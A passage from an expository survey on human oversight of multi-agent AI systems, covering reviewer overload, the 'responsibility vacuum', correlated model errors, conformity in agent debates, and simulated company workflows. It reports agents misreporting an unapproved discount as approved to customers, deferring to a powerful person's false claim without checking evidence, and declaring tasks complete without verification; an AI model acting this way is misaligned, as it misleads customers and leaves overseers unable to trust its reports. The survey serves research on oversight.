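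Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues revive her argument and see early signs of the problem among users of AI agents. However, much of the evidence on oversight is indirect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, observes that most earlier work either tests people on artificial checking tasks or makes conceptual arguments.

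Automation bias and a shortage of time need different remedies. A biased reviewer has time to check but doesn't. A reviewer with 96 memos and time to check only 24 would fall short even without bias, and no training would change that.

### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. If it is real, the reviewer's twenty-fourth check would be less thorough than her first. The evidence for decision fatigue is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

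Several large studies are consistent with decision fatigue. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) examined 26,501 loan applications at a bank and found that credit officers approved fewer around midday than early or late in the day. They estimated that the bank would have collected $509,023 more in one month if officers had approved loans at their early-morning rate all day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day.

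Patterns like these can have other causes, since the cases that come up at noon may differ from those at nine. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed a test to rule out such differences in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used calls to a Swedish medical advice line and fixed their analysis before they had the main data. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift took calls at the same time as nurses who had just started work, and which nurse got which call was essentially random. If fatigue mattered, the nurses finishing their shift should have rated more cases as urgent and chosen their own most common rating more often.

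Across 9,648 calls, the tired and the fresh nurses rated urgency almost identically. A second test compared calls before and after breaks and found small differences in the opposite direction to the prediction. In all the main tests, the data favoured no effect over decision fatigue by more than 22 to 1. In the raw figures, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning and 21.1% around midnight. This rise resembles fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues think it probably reflects who calls at night.

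The test measured the nurses' habits, not their mistakes, and Andersson and colleagues do not rule out weaker effects or effects in other settings. But the case for oversight saturation doesn't depend on decision fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve because an agent keeps asking for permission. This could happen within minutes, even to someone who isn't tired.

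### The responsibility vacuum

If a reviewer approves 72 memos unread, it is not clear in what sense she is responsible for them. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, give the problem a formal definition. Researchers had already used the term for hospitals where nobody clearly had the job of monitoring AI tools. For a decision D,

responsibility vacuum(D) ⇔ D occurred, and for every entity E: not (E had authority over D and E had capacity for D).

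An entity has authority if it has the formal right to trigger the decision and the organisation recognises it as the decision-maker, even if it does not understand the decision. It has capacity if, in the time available, it can work out what the decision is based on and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. Capacity requires time, attention and access to the original material. In the supplier case, the manager had authority but lacked capacity, and none of the agents had authority.

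Romanchuk and Bondar's main example is software development, where agents write code, automated checks test it and a person approves it. They call the rate at which agents produce decisions G and the rate at which a person can properly verify them H. While G is no greater than H, the person can understand what she approves. When G exceeds H by some factor τ, they argue, she no longer has enough time to understand a decision, and review becomes a ritual in which she signs because the indicators are green. The example reviewer can properly verify 24 memos a day. Eight agents produce 96, so G is four times H.

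The argument assumes that output can exceed any fixed human capacity, that a person must formally approve each decision, that nobody is responsible for decisions in batches, that the organisation favours speed over thoroughness, and that it assigns authority decision by decision. The argument applies only to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong.

The argument's weakest part is the threshold, τ. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a sudden change, after which verification stops working altogether, but they don't derive this from the five conditions. They don't measure τ and say the argument only needs it to exist. Such a point surely exists, since a reviewer with a thousand memos a day would have 29 seconds for each. But it is an empirical question whether a reviewer who has to check four memos in the time for one is already past it. The patent examiners became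 more lenient when they had less time, which is compatible with a gradual decline.

The argument also assumes that the reviewer spreads her time evenly. If she checks 24 memos properly and leaves 72 unread, the vacuum covers only the 72, and it arises because the rules require her to sign those too. Letting her record "not reviewed" would not give anyone the capacity to check the rest, but it would show the company which decisions nobody had understood.

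Their definition of meaningful verification partly determines the result, because confirming that a check has passed never counts, however reliable the check. But a manager who relies on an audited balance sheet hasn't counted the stock herself, and few people would say that nobody was responsible for her decision. She needs good grounds for trusting the audit and an understanding of what it leaves out.

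The definition also doesn't specify what counts as an entity. Five employees who each read one report properly and then decide together might have a joint capacity that none of them has alone. If the board also gives them joint authority, there may be no vacuum.

### Whether automated checks make the vacuum worse

Companies often respond to failures by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this widens the responsibility vacuum when reviewers are already overloaded. More checks produce more green indicators, which take less time to read than the work itself, so reviewers look at the work less. Over time, the company's procedures adapt to the indicators, and reviewers stop routinely reading the original material. Their capacity to review then falls even though their hours stay the same.

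An indicator may also show less than it seems to. Automated tests can show that a program runs and passes the existing tests, but not that those tests are adequate or that the program does what its owner wanted. In a schematic example, Romanchuk and Bondar describe an orchestrator that treats a task as complete when the agent has declared it complete, no subtasks remain open and the declaration has held for two rounds. None of these conditions requires anyone to have checked the result. Another component might accept a statement that the tests passed without running the tests itself. For the supplier memo, a check might similarly confirm that every claim has a citation without detecting that three citations lead back to one press release.

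Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure this effect, but some observations are consistent with it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would follow its plan.

A wider vacuum can still come with fewer errors. Suppose an automated check removes half of the defective memos before the reviewer sees them. If she then approved everything unread, 4.8 of the day's 9.6 defects would get through, compared with 7.44 when she checks a sample. In this example, any automated check that catches more than 22.5% of defects would let fewer through than her sampling does. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that automated checks improve correctness. Their claim concerns responsibility, and the example supports it because nobody at the company would understand the memos she approved.

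Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. A company can limit the agents' output to what people can verify. In the example, this means running two agents instead of eight, which each day avoids 7.2 undetected defects but gives up 64.8 sound memos. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each decision. Or it can let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation, which they say formalises the responsibility vacuum without removing it.

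Responsibility for batches suits repetitive work. The owner of 96 routine memos a day can estimate the defect rate from her sample, decide whether it is acceptable and stop the agents if it rises. This works much less well for a one-off decision such as buying a supplier, because there is no batch to sample.

### Finding the agent and finding the person

Successful causal attribution identifies only the agent, not the person who answers for it. Reid and colleagues treat the failure to link a known agent to an accountable person or organisation as a separate problem, which they call a failure of principal attribution.

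Causes are hard to identify because information about what happened is spread across several agents' working records. In the supplier case, the simplest obstacle would be missing records. If the log doesn't show which reports the contracts agent had read when it dropped its objection, investigators can only guess why it did so.

Even if the log is complete, it contains hundreds of steps, and several could have been decisive, including the instruction to revise the drafts, each of the favourable reports and the rule that the summary use only final drafts. More detail may not show which step was decisive, although Reid and colleagues regard this as another matter of better record-keeping. Investigators would have to rerun the process with one step changed and see whether the clause survives, and they would need many reruns because agents can behave differently from one run to the next. Later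 experiments measure how accurately people and programs find the decisive step.

Sometimes no single step is decisive. Suppose the contracts agent would have given way after reading any three favourable reports, and it read four. Removing any one would still leave three, so by this test none of the four caused the failure, although together they did. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that investigators can attribute the outcome only to the whole set of agents.

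Principal attribution can fail even when everyone knows which agent was at fault. The contracts agent may have used an account that the legal and purchasing departments share. It may have served several departments without recording whose task it was doing. Or the company may never have linked the agent's identity to a responsible employee. Reid and colleagues consider these gaps in ordinary access management that existing standards can close.

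Neither kind of attribution removes a responsibility vacuum. Romanchuk and Bondar describe an inquiry in which the reviewer points to the automated checks, the checks relied on the agent's report, and the orchestrator confirmed only that the agent had finished. The record is complete and every component has a known owner, but the inquiry finds no one who both authorised the decision and understood it.

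### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

These problems are older than AI agents. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which it is hard to say who is morally responsible for a decision because many officials contributed to it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the problem as the question of how to assign responsibility within large groups. Diffuse causation is a version of this problem in which the contributors are software.

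*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that responsibility is harder to assign among agents than among people. In human organisations, a chain of command determines who is responsible. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of the specialists' reasoning, while each specialist controls its own step but lacks the wider context. This describes the agents well, but the company's chain of command still exists above them. Reid and colleagues consider attribution manageable, with the right records and identities, when one organisation runs every agent.

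The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, writing about machines that learn and whose makers can't control or predict what they will do. According to the summary in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions. The paper extends his argument to AI agents, whose behaviour neither the developer nor the user can fully predict.

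Matthias's gap comes from unpredictability and the responsibility vacuum comes from volume, so they need different remedies. Cutting output from 96 memos to 12 would remove the vacuum by giving the reviewer time to understand each memo, but it would not make the agents more predictable. The gap is less troubling for agents that only advise, though, because a reviewer with enough time can reject a bad memo before it does harm.

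Writers do not use the terms "responsibility gap" and "responsibility void" consistently. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that they can refer to cases involving machines that are not moral agents, groups that are responsible when no member is, or voting procedures that produce outcomes for which no individual is responsible.

Suppose three analysts are assessing a purchase that makes sense only if the main customer stays and the factory passes inspection. The first expects both, the second expects only the customer to stay, and the third expects only the factory to pass. A two-to-one majority supports each condition, so a memo that combines the majority views recommends the purchase, although two of the three analysts would reject it. In research on voting, Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure of this kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility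 (roughly, different members answering for different parts of a decision) only if one member decides alone.

This helps to explain why companies want a single decision owner. But the theorem concerns who determines the outcome, so a manager who signs whatever the orchestrator recommends is only formally the sole decision-maker.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish analysed several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. She found that responsibility could fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

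The responsibility vacuum and the moral crumple zone can describe the same event. Here, nobody had both authority and capacity, and the board blames the manager because she signed the form. Whether the blame is unfair depends on what she could have done. If she could have refused to sign or demanded another week, she had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests. If the company expected her to sign by evening regardless of what was in the memo, the idea fits her case.

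### Assigning responsibility in advance

One reply to all of these problems is for a company to decide who is responsible before anything fails. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its output, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive agent after a failure. The company could name an owner for its team of analyst agents and make her answer for every memo they produce, whichever agent makes a mistake.

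This works well when causation is diffuse, because somebody must answer even when no single step was decisive. It also closes the gap between agents and people if the company keeps the assignment up to date. It may improve checking too. *Check the box!* cites flight-simulator research in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The assignment does not necessarily settle who is legally liable.

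*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with robot swarms, distinguishes four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, no human can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, those involved can't explain why a decision came out as it did. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public bodies. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

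Naming someone as the owner gives her a motive to prevent harm but no more time to read. It does not make it any fairer to blame her for a clause she could not have known about, and it does not enable her to tell the board why the contracts agent dropped its objection. If the appointment brings only blame, it creates a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong.

The role is more useful if it comes with power over the causes of saturation. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or undo actions, and that companies should set a maximum review load per person. An owner with these powers can understand the decision to run eight agents with one reviewer, even though she can't understand all 96 memos, because she knows how many memos the agents write, how many the reviewer can check and roughly how many defects get through. She has the authority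 and capacity to make that decision, so she can fairly answer for it even when nobody can answer for a particular memo.

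## Experiments on agents that discuss and vote

How far to trust agreement among five analyst agents depends on how often agents make the same mistakes and what they do after reading one another's answers. Researchers have measured both, mainly using exam questions with known answers. None of these experiments required a person to make a decision based on the agents' work.

### How often different models make the same mistake

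Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. Each model answered alone, so the results describe potential team members but not their discussions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often they chose the same wrong answer. They excluded questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions by both being right.

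In the study's headline result, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. This figure comes from 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, so two models choosing among these at random would agree a third of the time. In a second set, 349 models answered 12,032 questions and agreed on 42.3% of their shared errors. This was higher relative to chance agreement, which was only 12.7% because most of these questions had ten options.

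Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options in an exam are more tempting than others, and two students who have never met may choose the same one. Some apparent errors are also due to mistakes in the exam. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. The paper attributes some of this near-unanimity to flawed questions.

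The 60% figure also can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number of independent opinions, because the formula depends on how often two models are wrong on the same questions, and the 60% describes only how often their answers match when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this in another test, in which they had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make five such models worth about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much the models' errors overlap, because the researchers compared all the models with the same human ratings. If a human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to share an error.

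Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors, but not by much. In the larger set of exam results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. In the smaller set, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

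Different names can also make two models seem more independent than they are. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two, so a customer who bought both for variety would have had no warning of the overlap.

Shared errors also make one model a poor judge of another. When the researchers used a strong model's answers to mark other models, wrong answers that matched the strong model's counted as correct. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the strong model. The second model in Microsoft's Critique could make similar mistakes if it relied on what it had learned in training. Checking the report's sources, which the researchers' marking method did not involve, could prevent some of them.

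Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. The rankings of twenty models within one company's personnel department would presumably overlap in much the same way, so rejection by all twenty would not count as twenty independent assessments.

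### What happens when agents read one another's answers

Agents that share few errors at the start can come to share more during a discussion. In an October 2026 study, Pitre and colleagues looked for this by running 7,300 tasks with teams of agents, mostly in groups of three, five or seven. The tasks came from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The agents used freely downloadable models, some of them small, so leading commercial models might behave differently.

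In most of the non-programming tasks, each agent first answered alone and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It then saw the others' answers, confidence ratings and explanations, and could revise its own answer. The discussion ended when all agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose an answer.

In 13.5% of these debates, a minority of agents started with the right answer but the group finished with a wrong one. In 5.8%, a correct minority won against a wrong majority. Correct minorities therefore won about 30% of the time, and less often in larger teams. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

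| Agents in the team | Debates in which a correct minority lost | Debates in which a correct minority prevailed | Share of correct minorities that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4% | 7.9% | 41% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 4.1% | 22% |
| 7 | 17.7% | 2.5% | 12% |

A lone dissenter faces two opponents in a team of three but as many as six in a team of seven. Conformity bias would produce this decline, but the decline doesn't prove that agents gave way only because they were outnumbered. They saw one another's reasoning as well as the answers, so a bad argument may have persuaded them. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to show agents a majority's answer without its reasons. The contracts agent in the supplier case also read complete reports, so its log wouldn't be enough to separate them either.

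Discussion nevertheless did more good than harm. It turned a wrong initial majority into a right final answer in 20.7% of debates and a right majority into a wrong answer in 3.6%. The initial majority was right in 38.7% of debates and the final answer in 55.8%. Part of this gain probably came from agents that first said "unknown" and later copied a correct answer, rather than from agents correcting errors. In 46% of debates, at least one agent gave no definite answer at some point.

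Discussion made the group less accurate only on the ethics questions. The initial majority was right 70.5% of the time and the final answer 61.5%, and correct minorities lost in 28.8% of debates. This is possibly because agents often have no document or calculation that can settle an ethical question. Many business decisions include a question of this kind. The analysts can look up the termination clause, but not how much risk the company should accept.

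### How often agents took agreement as proof

Pitre and colleagues examined 3,211 of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, leaving out those that lasted only one round. Language models then described each failure and assigned it to categories, often several.

In 32.8% of these failed debates, agents agreed because others did, or treated the consensus as evidence, without checking the answer independently. Pitre and colleagues call this social convergence without verification. It is one type of premature consensus, which they found in 59.6% of failed debates. Both percentages are shares of failed debates, not of all debates.

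In a comparison limited to six datasets, the researchers found that agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and also in 20% of successful ones. However, they told the model describing the failures that the group had failed and asked it to explain why, while they did not tell the model describing the successes how the debates had ended. A model asked to explain a failure is more likely to find a fault, so the true difference is probably smaller.

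Three human annotators read each of 200 failed debates, and the automatic labels matched their agreed judgements fairly well (a score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). This supports the labels for failures, but the researchers labelled successes differently.

Most new errors appeared in the second round, when agents first saw what the others thought. When all agents agreed immediately, they were right about 82% of the time, compared with 46% when the debate went on. This fits the theoretical case in which some questions are harder than others for every agent, so disagreement suggests that a question is hard. Five matching first drafts would therefore be better evidence for a manager than five matching final drafts, but she can't tell from a memo based only on final drafts whether the first drafts matched.

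Giving agents evidence reduced failures more than changing the teams did. On two sets of questions that required several linked facts, providing relevant documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures on the same questions. Pitre and colleagues also describe more failures to correct errors in teams built on a single model than in teams that mixed models, but the two kinds of team answered different questions, which could explain the difference.

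### An audit of medical teams

Many of the arrangements that companies use are more complex than a general debate because the agents have job titles and a coordinating agent writes the conclusion. In *MedAgentAudit*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined six published designs for teams of medical agents, most of which have such a coordinator. In one, agents playing doctors comment on a coordinator's draft until they all accept it. In another, a supervisor decides whether an open discussion has reached a consensus. A third, ReConcile, has no coordinator and takes a vote that gives more weight to more confident agents.

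The current version of the study covers 14,400 cases, which are runs on 600 questions rather than separate patients. Gu and colleagues took 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, half of which involved images, and put each question through all six designs using four different models. Every agent in a run used the same model, which made the designs easier to compare but also meant that the agents had the same gaps in their knowledge.

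A language model read 720 records of discussions and described what had gone wrong. Two clinical experts reviewed the descriptions and merged them into a common list of possible failures. The audit covers ten types, including misread images, false medical statements, unsuitable roles, unresolved conflicts and agents that contradict their earlier statements. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, checked for these failures at set points during each run and recorded its reasons without interfering.

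Agents repeated their initial views in 98.42% of cases. Repetition is harmless when the view is right, and in an earlier version of the study all agents were right from the start in 68.6% of the successful cases. But restating views gives a reader no new evidence, however long the discussion is. Authority bias, in which an agent's authority counts for more than its evidence, affected 28.76% of cases. The groups suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases (about 740).

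The 5.11% is a share of all cases, but most cases had no correct minority to suppress. This failure can't occur if all agents are right from the start, or all are wrong. The chance that a correct minority will lose once it has spoken up must therefore be higher than 5.11%. If such minorities appeared in a tenth of the cases, for example, they would have lost about half the time.

Gu and colleagues tested how well the automatic auditor agreed with human judgement. Good agreement is particularly important because the auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, was also one of the audited models. It might overlook a false medical statement that it would have made itself, just as the judges in the study of correlated errors accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Agreement averaged over all the models could hide this leniency towards its own mistakes.

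#### Why a later paper gives a much higher figure

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* gives a rate of 24 to 38% for suppressed minority opinions, which is five to seven times the current figure because the paper cites the earlier version of the study. The range matches the averages of the six team designs, from 24.17% for ReConcile to 38.46% for MDAgents, although the paper describes it as a difference between datasets. Rates varied much more between datasets, and ColaCare, for example, had a rate of 11% on standard medical exam questions and 82% on questions for specialists.

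The earlier counting method probably explains most of the gap. Gu and colleagues placed each case in one of four patterns: a correct minority wins, a correct minority loses, a correct majority holds, or a wrong minority misleads the majority. None of these covers a case in which every agent is wrong from the start, although the same study found that such errors were common. Yet the four shares add up to 100% for most designs and datasets, so these cases must have been either assigned to one of the four patterns or left out of the total.

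The earlier version's "correct minority loses" category seems to have included nearly every wrong answer, whether or not any agent had ever been right. ColaCare got 83% of the specialist questions wrong, and the two patterns that end in a wrong answer account for 84% of its cases. On the standard exam questions, it got 13% wrong, and the same two patterns account for 12%. The other designs show a similar match, except MDAgents. The current version counts a case only if a correct minority view appeared first, so its figure of 5.11% is the better estimate. The two versions also used different models and auditors, which may explain some of the gap.

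The earlier version's hand-coded results already pointed to a lower number, since suppression of a correct minority made up 5.9% of the failures identified. The 5.11% is a share of cases rather than failures, so the closeness of the two figures may be a coincidence.

#### Evidence lost on the way to a conclusion

The earlier version also tracked individual facts through the discussion. An auditing model marked the facts necessary for a correct diagnosis and checked whether they were still present at the end. The six designs lost between 11% and 63% of these facts, and four of them lost more than 40%. The greatest losses tended to occur when a coordinating agent combined the others' contributions. In the supplier case, the contracts agent's clause would have had to be kept at this same step.

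More discussion helped with this problem. In designs with several rounds, the share of key facts that agents retained recovered to about 70% in the second round. The share of major disagreements that nobody addressed fell from 66% at the end of the first round to 31% at the end of the third. But as discussions progressed, the rate at which the final answer followed the majority instead of the best-supported argument rose from 20.7% to 35.1%. A company that adds rounds may therefore get a fuller record of the arguments but a decision that depends less on them.

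These percentages depend on which facts an AI model labelled as necessary and which argument it rated best. They are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how much a hospital or company would lose.

### Confidence before and after discussion

ReConcile gives confident agents more weight, and a manager reading several reports may do the same. Weighting by confidence helps only if agents are more confident when they are right. Pitre and colleagues tested this by comparing the confidence ratings from the first and last rounds of each debate.

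Agents' confidence rose by an average of 5.5 points in debates where the group ended up right and 10.5 points in debates where it ended up wrong. In the last round, they rated their confidence at 93.1 in the successful debates and 89.3 in the failed ones. These figures imply that the gap shrank from nearly 9 points before the discussion to less than 4 points after it, so confidence, already a weak sign of a correct answer, became a weaker one.

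The ratings were also far too high. A well-calibrated agent is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. About half of the study's 7,300 runs ended with a wrong answer, yet average confidence in the last round was around 90 whether the answer was right or wrong. Some increase in confidence may have been justified, since the groups' answers improved overall. But a manager who saw only the final ratings would have had almost no way to tell whether a debate had failed.

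Agents also grew more confident after changing their minds, by 10.6 points in debates that reached the correct answer and 7.4 points in those that didn't. If the contracts agent behaved the same way, it would recommend the purchase more confidently than it had opposed it, and its final draft would not show that it had changed its position.

These results concern the numerical confidence ratings that agents give when asked. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence in other ways, such as asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer changes. The experiment doesn't show whether discussion would distort that measure too.

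### When a team does better than one agent

Exam questions may give teams too little to do, because an agent that only has to pick an option can't divide a large search with others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and MIT therefore tested agents on tasks that required many steps and the use of tools. Their six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line work.

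The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and the system combines their results. In a centralised team, everything passes through an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, agents exchange messages directly. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct messages. The study tested 260 combinations of team, task and model, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

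The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent. This gain is relative, so if the single agent had completed 40% of the tasks, the team would have completed about 72%. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better on web research. On planning, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent, and independent agents did worst.

The financial result is important because the team had no larger computing budget than the single agent, a condition under which Tran and Kiela had found no advantage for teams. The tasks may explain the difference, since financial analysis often has parts that agents can research separately.

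The study also measured how much errors in the agents' working steps multiplied. They grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. The researchers attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch errors before combining the results. These factors do not measure wrong final answers, so a centralised team can multiply errors in its working steps and still finish with better results, as happened in financial analysis.

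The bad result for independent agents does not contradict the theory that independent opinions are the most valuable, because the theory concerns votes among agents that all answer the same question. It does not imply that agents will do well when they work separately and nobody checks their output. An orchestrator can check that output, but it does not guarantee a better answer, because it can also lose evidence or side with a wrong majority, as some coordinators did in the medical designs.

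Kim, Gu and colleagues derive from their results the rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make performance worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks of a given type. At that point there is less left to improve, and coordination still uses up resources. Teams are also less suited to tasks that require many tools, because the agents share a fixed budget and each has less left for using the tools.

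The statistical model correctly picked the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back for testing. It predicted team performance much less well, explaining only about 37% of the variation. A company could therefore use it to choose between arrangements, but not to estimate how often the chosen one would be right.

To apply the 45% rule, a company must know how often a single agent succeeds. No such figure exists for the decision to buy a supplier, but the company can measure one for parts of the work. For example, the manufacturer could give one agent fifty old contracts in which its lawyers have already identified the termination clauses, count how many of those clauses the agent finds, and run a team of agents on the same contracts with the same budget.

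## Experiments on simulated company workflows and on tracing faults

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues from LMU Munich, Microsoft and Notre Dame simulated five company workflows. Unlike the agents in the debates and medical teams, these agents had customers to answer, approval rules to follow and superiors to please. The group's framework, EAIR, defines thirteen ways interaction between agents can break an organisation's rules, and each workflow tests one of them.

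### How the simulations work

In each workflow, the model under test plays agents with job titles, access rights and written policies who carry out an office task. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, plays the parties they deal with, such as a customer seeking compensation. A program determines the result when a payment ledger or activity log is enough to establish it, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges any results that need interpretation.

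In each workflow, the researchers tested ten models from seven suppliers, none of them Anthropic or Google. Of the 1,158 runs they analysed, 1,020 were of the five workflows, 48 were from a follow-up experiment, and 90 had a single agent review a contract.

A run counts as an interaction failure only if it meets EAIR's four criteria. Together, these require recorded evidence that an interaction helped to break a company requirement and that the requirement was still broken at the end. An agent that repeats a colleague's invented figure with its source and caveats intact has only passed on a single agent's error, but one that drops the caveats or files the figure as verified has contributed to it. An error that a later agent stops in time doesn't count as a failure, but the researchers record it separately.

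### How an inclination became an approval

The discount workflow tests whether doubts survive a series of handoffs. A customer renewing a contract wants 18% off, and a finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to agree. The decision belongs to a pricing committee, which wasn't at the meeting and hasn't received the request. Only the first of six agents sees the transcript, and the others work from documents that earlier agents wrote.

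Ma and colleagues follow one run through its handoffs:

1. The first agent summarises the meeting and leaves out that the manager's support was tentative.
2. The next agent updates the customer record, where it must choose one of four statuses. None of them fits, and it enters one that implies a review, although nobody has submitted the request.
3. The next two handoffs preserve the information that the discount still needs approval.
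4. When the different versions come together at the end, they turn into a claim that the discount has approval, and the customer receives it by email. The agent that sends the claim had itself recognised earlier that the approval was missing.

The manager's hedge and the status of the decision usually got lost at different points. The first summary dropped the hedge in 137 of 146 runs but misreported the decision in only 3. The customer record then misreported the decision in 43 of 150 runs. The form for that record had no option for "one manager is inclined to agree" and allowed only 200 characters of notes. Details of what the discount covered stayed almost unchanged, so a reader who checked only those would have found few errors.

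In 50 runs, an agent had to combine a customer record and a summary that disagreed. The agent chose the version closer to an approval 41 times and the more cautious one 9 times. It never pointed out the contradiction.

The final email misstated whether anyone had approved or submitted the discount in 38 of 150 runs (25.3%). Because agents sent an email in only 100 runs, 38% of the emails customers received were wrong. Errors appeared at an earlier step in 96 runs, but later checks kept them from reaching the customer in 60 of these. In 35 of those 60 runs, the agent that decided whether to send the email stopped the error. The manager in the supplier case has a similar role, but instead of a short email, she has to judge a memo based on five long reports.

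Ma and colleagues also ran five versions of the workflow, 30 times each. Removing the time pressure reduced the number of wrong emails from 9 to 5, partly because agents held back 17 emails instead of 9. Adding fields about the approver to the customer record increased the number of wrong emails to 12. The researchers suggest that agents may have treated the completed fields as evidence that a review had happened. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but the extra fields didn't stop agents from sending wrong emails.

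### Whether agents check a powerful person's claim

In a second workflow, a payment system failed for 47 minutes because an internal update cut its database connections from 200 to 20. A reporting agent wrongly blames an outside vendor, and a reviewing agent can read up to two records before it publishes the official cause. The researchers changed only who made this false claim and ran each version 120 times.

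Reviewers publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.000003). The rate was 6.7% when the claim came from a senior lawyer without that control. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor when the vice-president made the claim.

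Most of the difference came from runs in which the reviewer didn't look at the evidence. Reviewers opened no relevant record in 26 of the 120 runs with the vice-president and 3 of the 120 with the intern. Across all four versions, they blamed the vendor in 37 of the 42 runs in which they opened no relevant record, but in only 2 of the other 438. The published cause matched the reviewer's private assessment in all but 3 of the 480 runs, so reviewers rarely hid a different conclusion from the vice-president.

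Runs with the vice-president were also the fastest, averaging 36 minutes compared with 43 to 44 for the others. A company that judged its agents by how quickly they closed incidents would have given the highest rating to the runs with the least careful reviews.

The simulation gave reviewers reasons not to check. Opening a restricted record used 20 minutes of a 30-minute deadline and, when the vice-president had power over the reviewer, also raised a career-risk score. The result therefore doesn't show whether an impressive title alone would have had the same effect.

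The follow-up experiment tested the effects of the reporter's title and power separately. It used three models, two of which the researchers had chosen because they were susceptible in the main study. Giving the reporter power over the reviewer raised the share of wrong causes by 25 percentage points, whether the reporter was a vice-president or an engineer. Changing the title from engineer to vice-president lowered the share by 8.3 points. But the experiment had only 48 runs. Among the 24 matched pairs, power made the outcome worse in seven and better in one, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0703). The experiment suggests that power matters more than title, but doesn't establish it.

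### Sending work to the wrong reviewer

In the contract workflow, an orchestrator has 12 hours to arrange a review of a software contract worth $180,000 a year. A legal agent, a commercial agent and a general analyst each describe how capable they are, and the orchestrator picks one. Only the legal agent can open the company policies needed to judge the most important clause, which concerns where the vendor may process data.

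The orchestrator did not use the legal agent in 149 of 240 runs (62.1%). It sent 57.1% of the reviews to the general analyst, which found the problem with the clause in 35.4% of its reviews, compared with 84.1% for the legal agent. The reviewers did not all receive the contract under the same conditions, but the gap is consistent with their different access to the policies.

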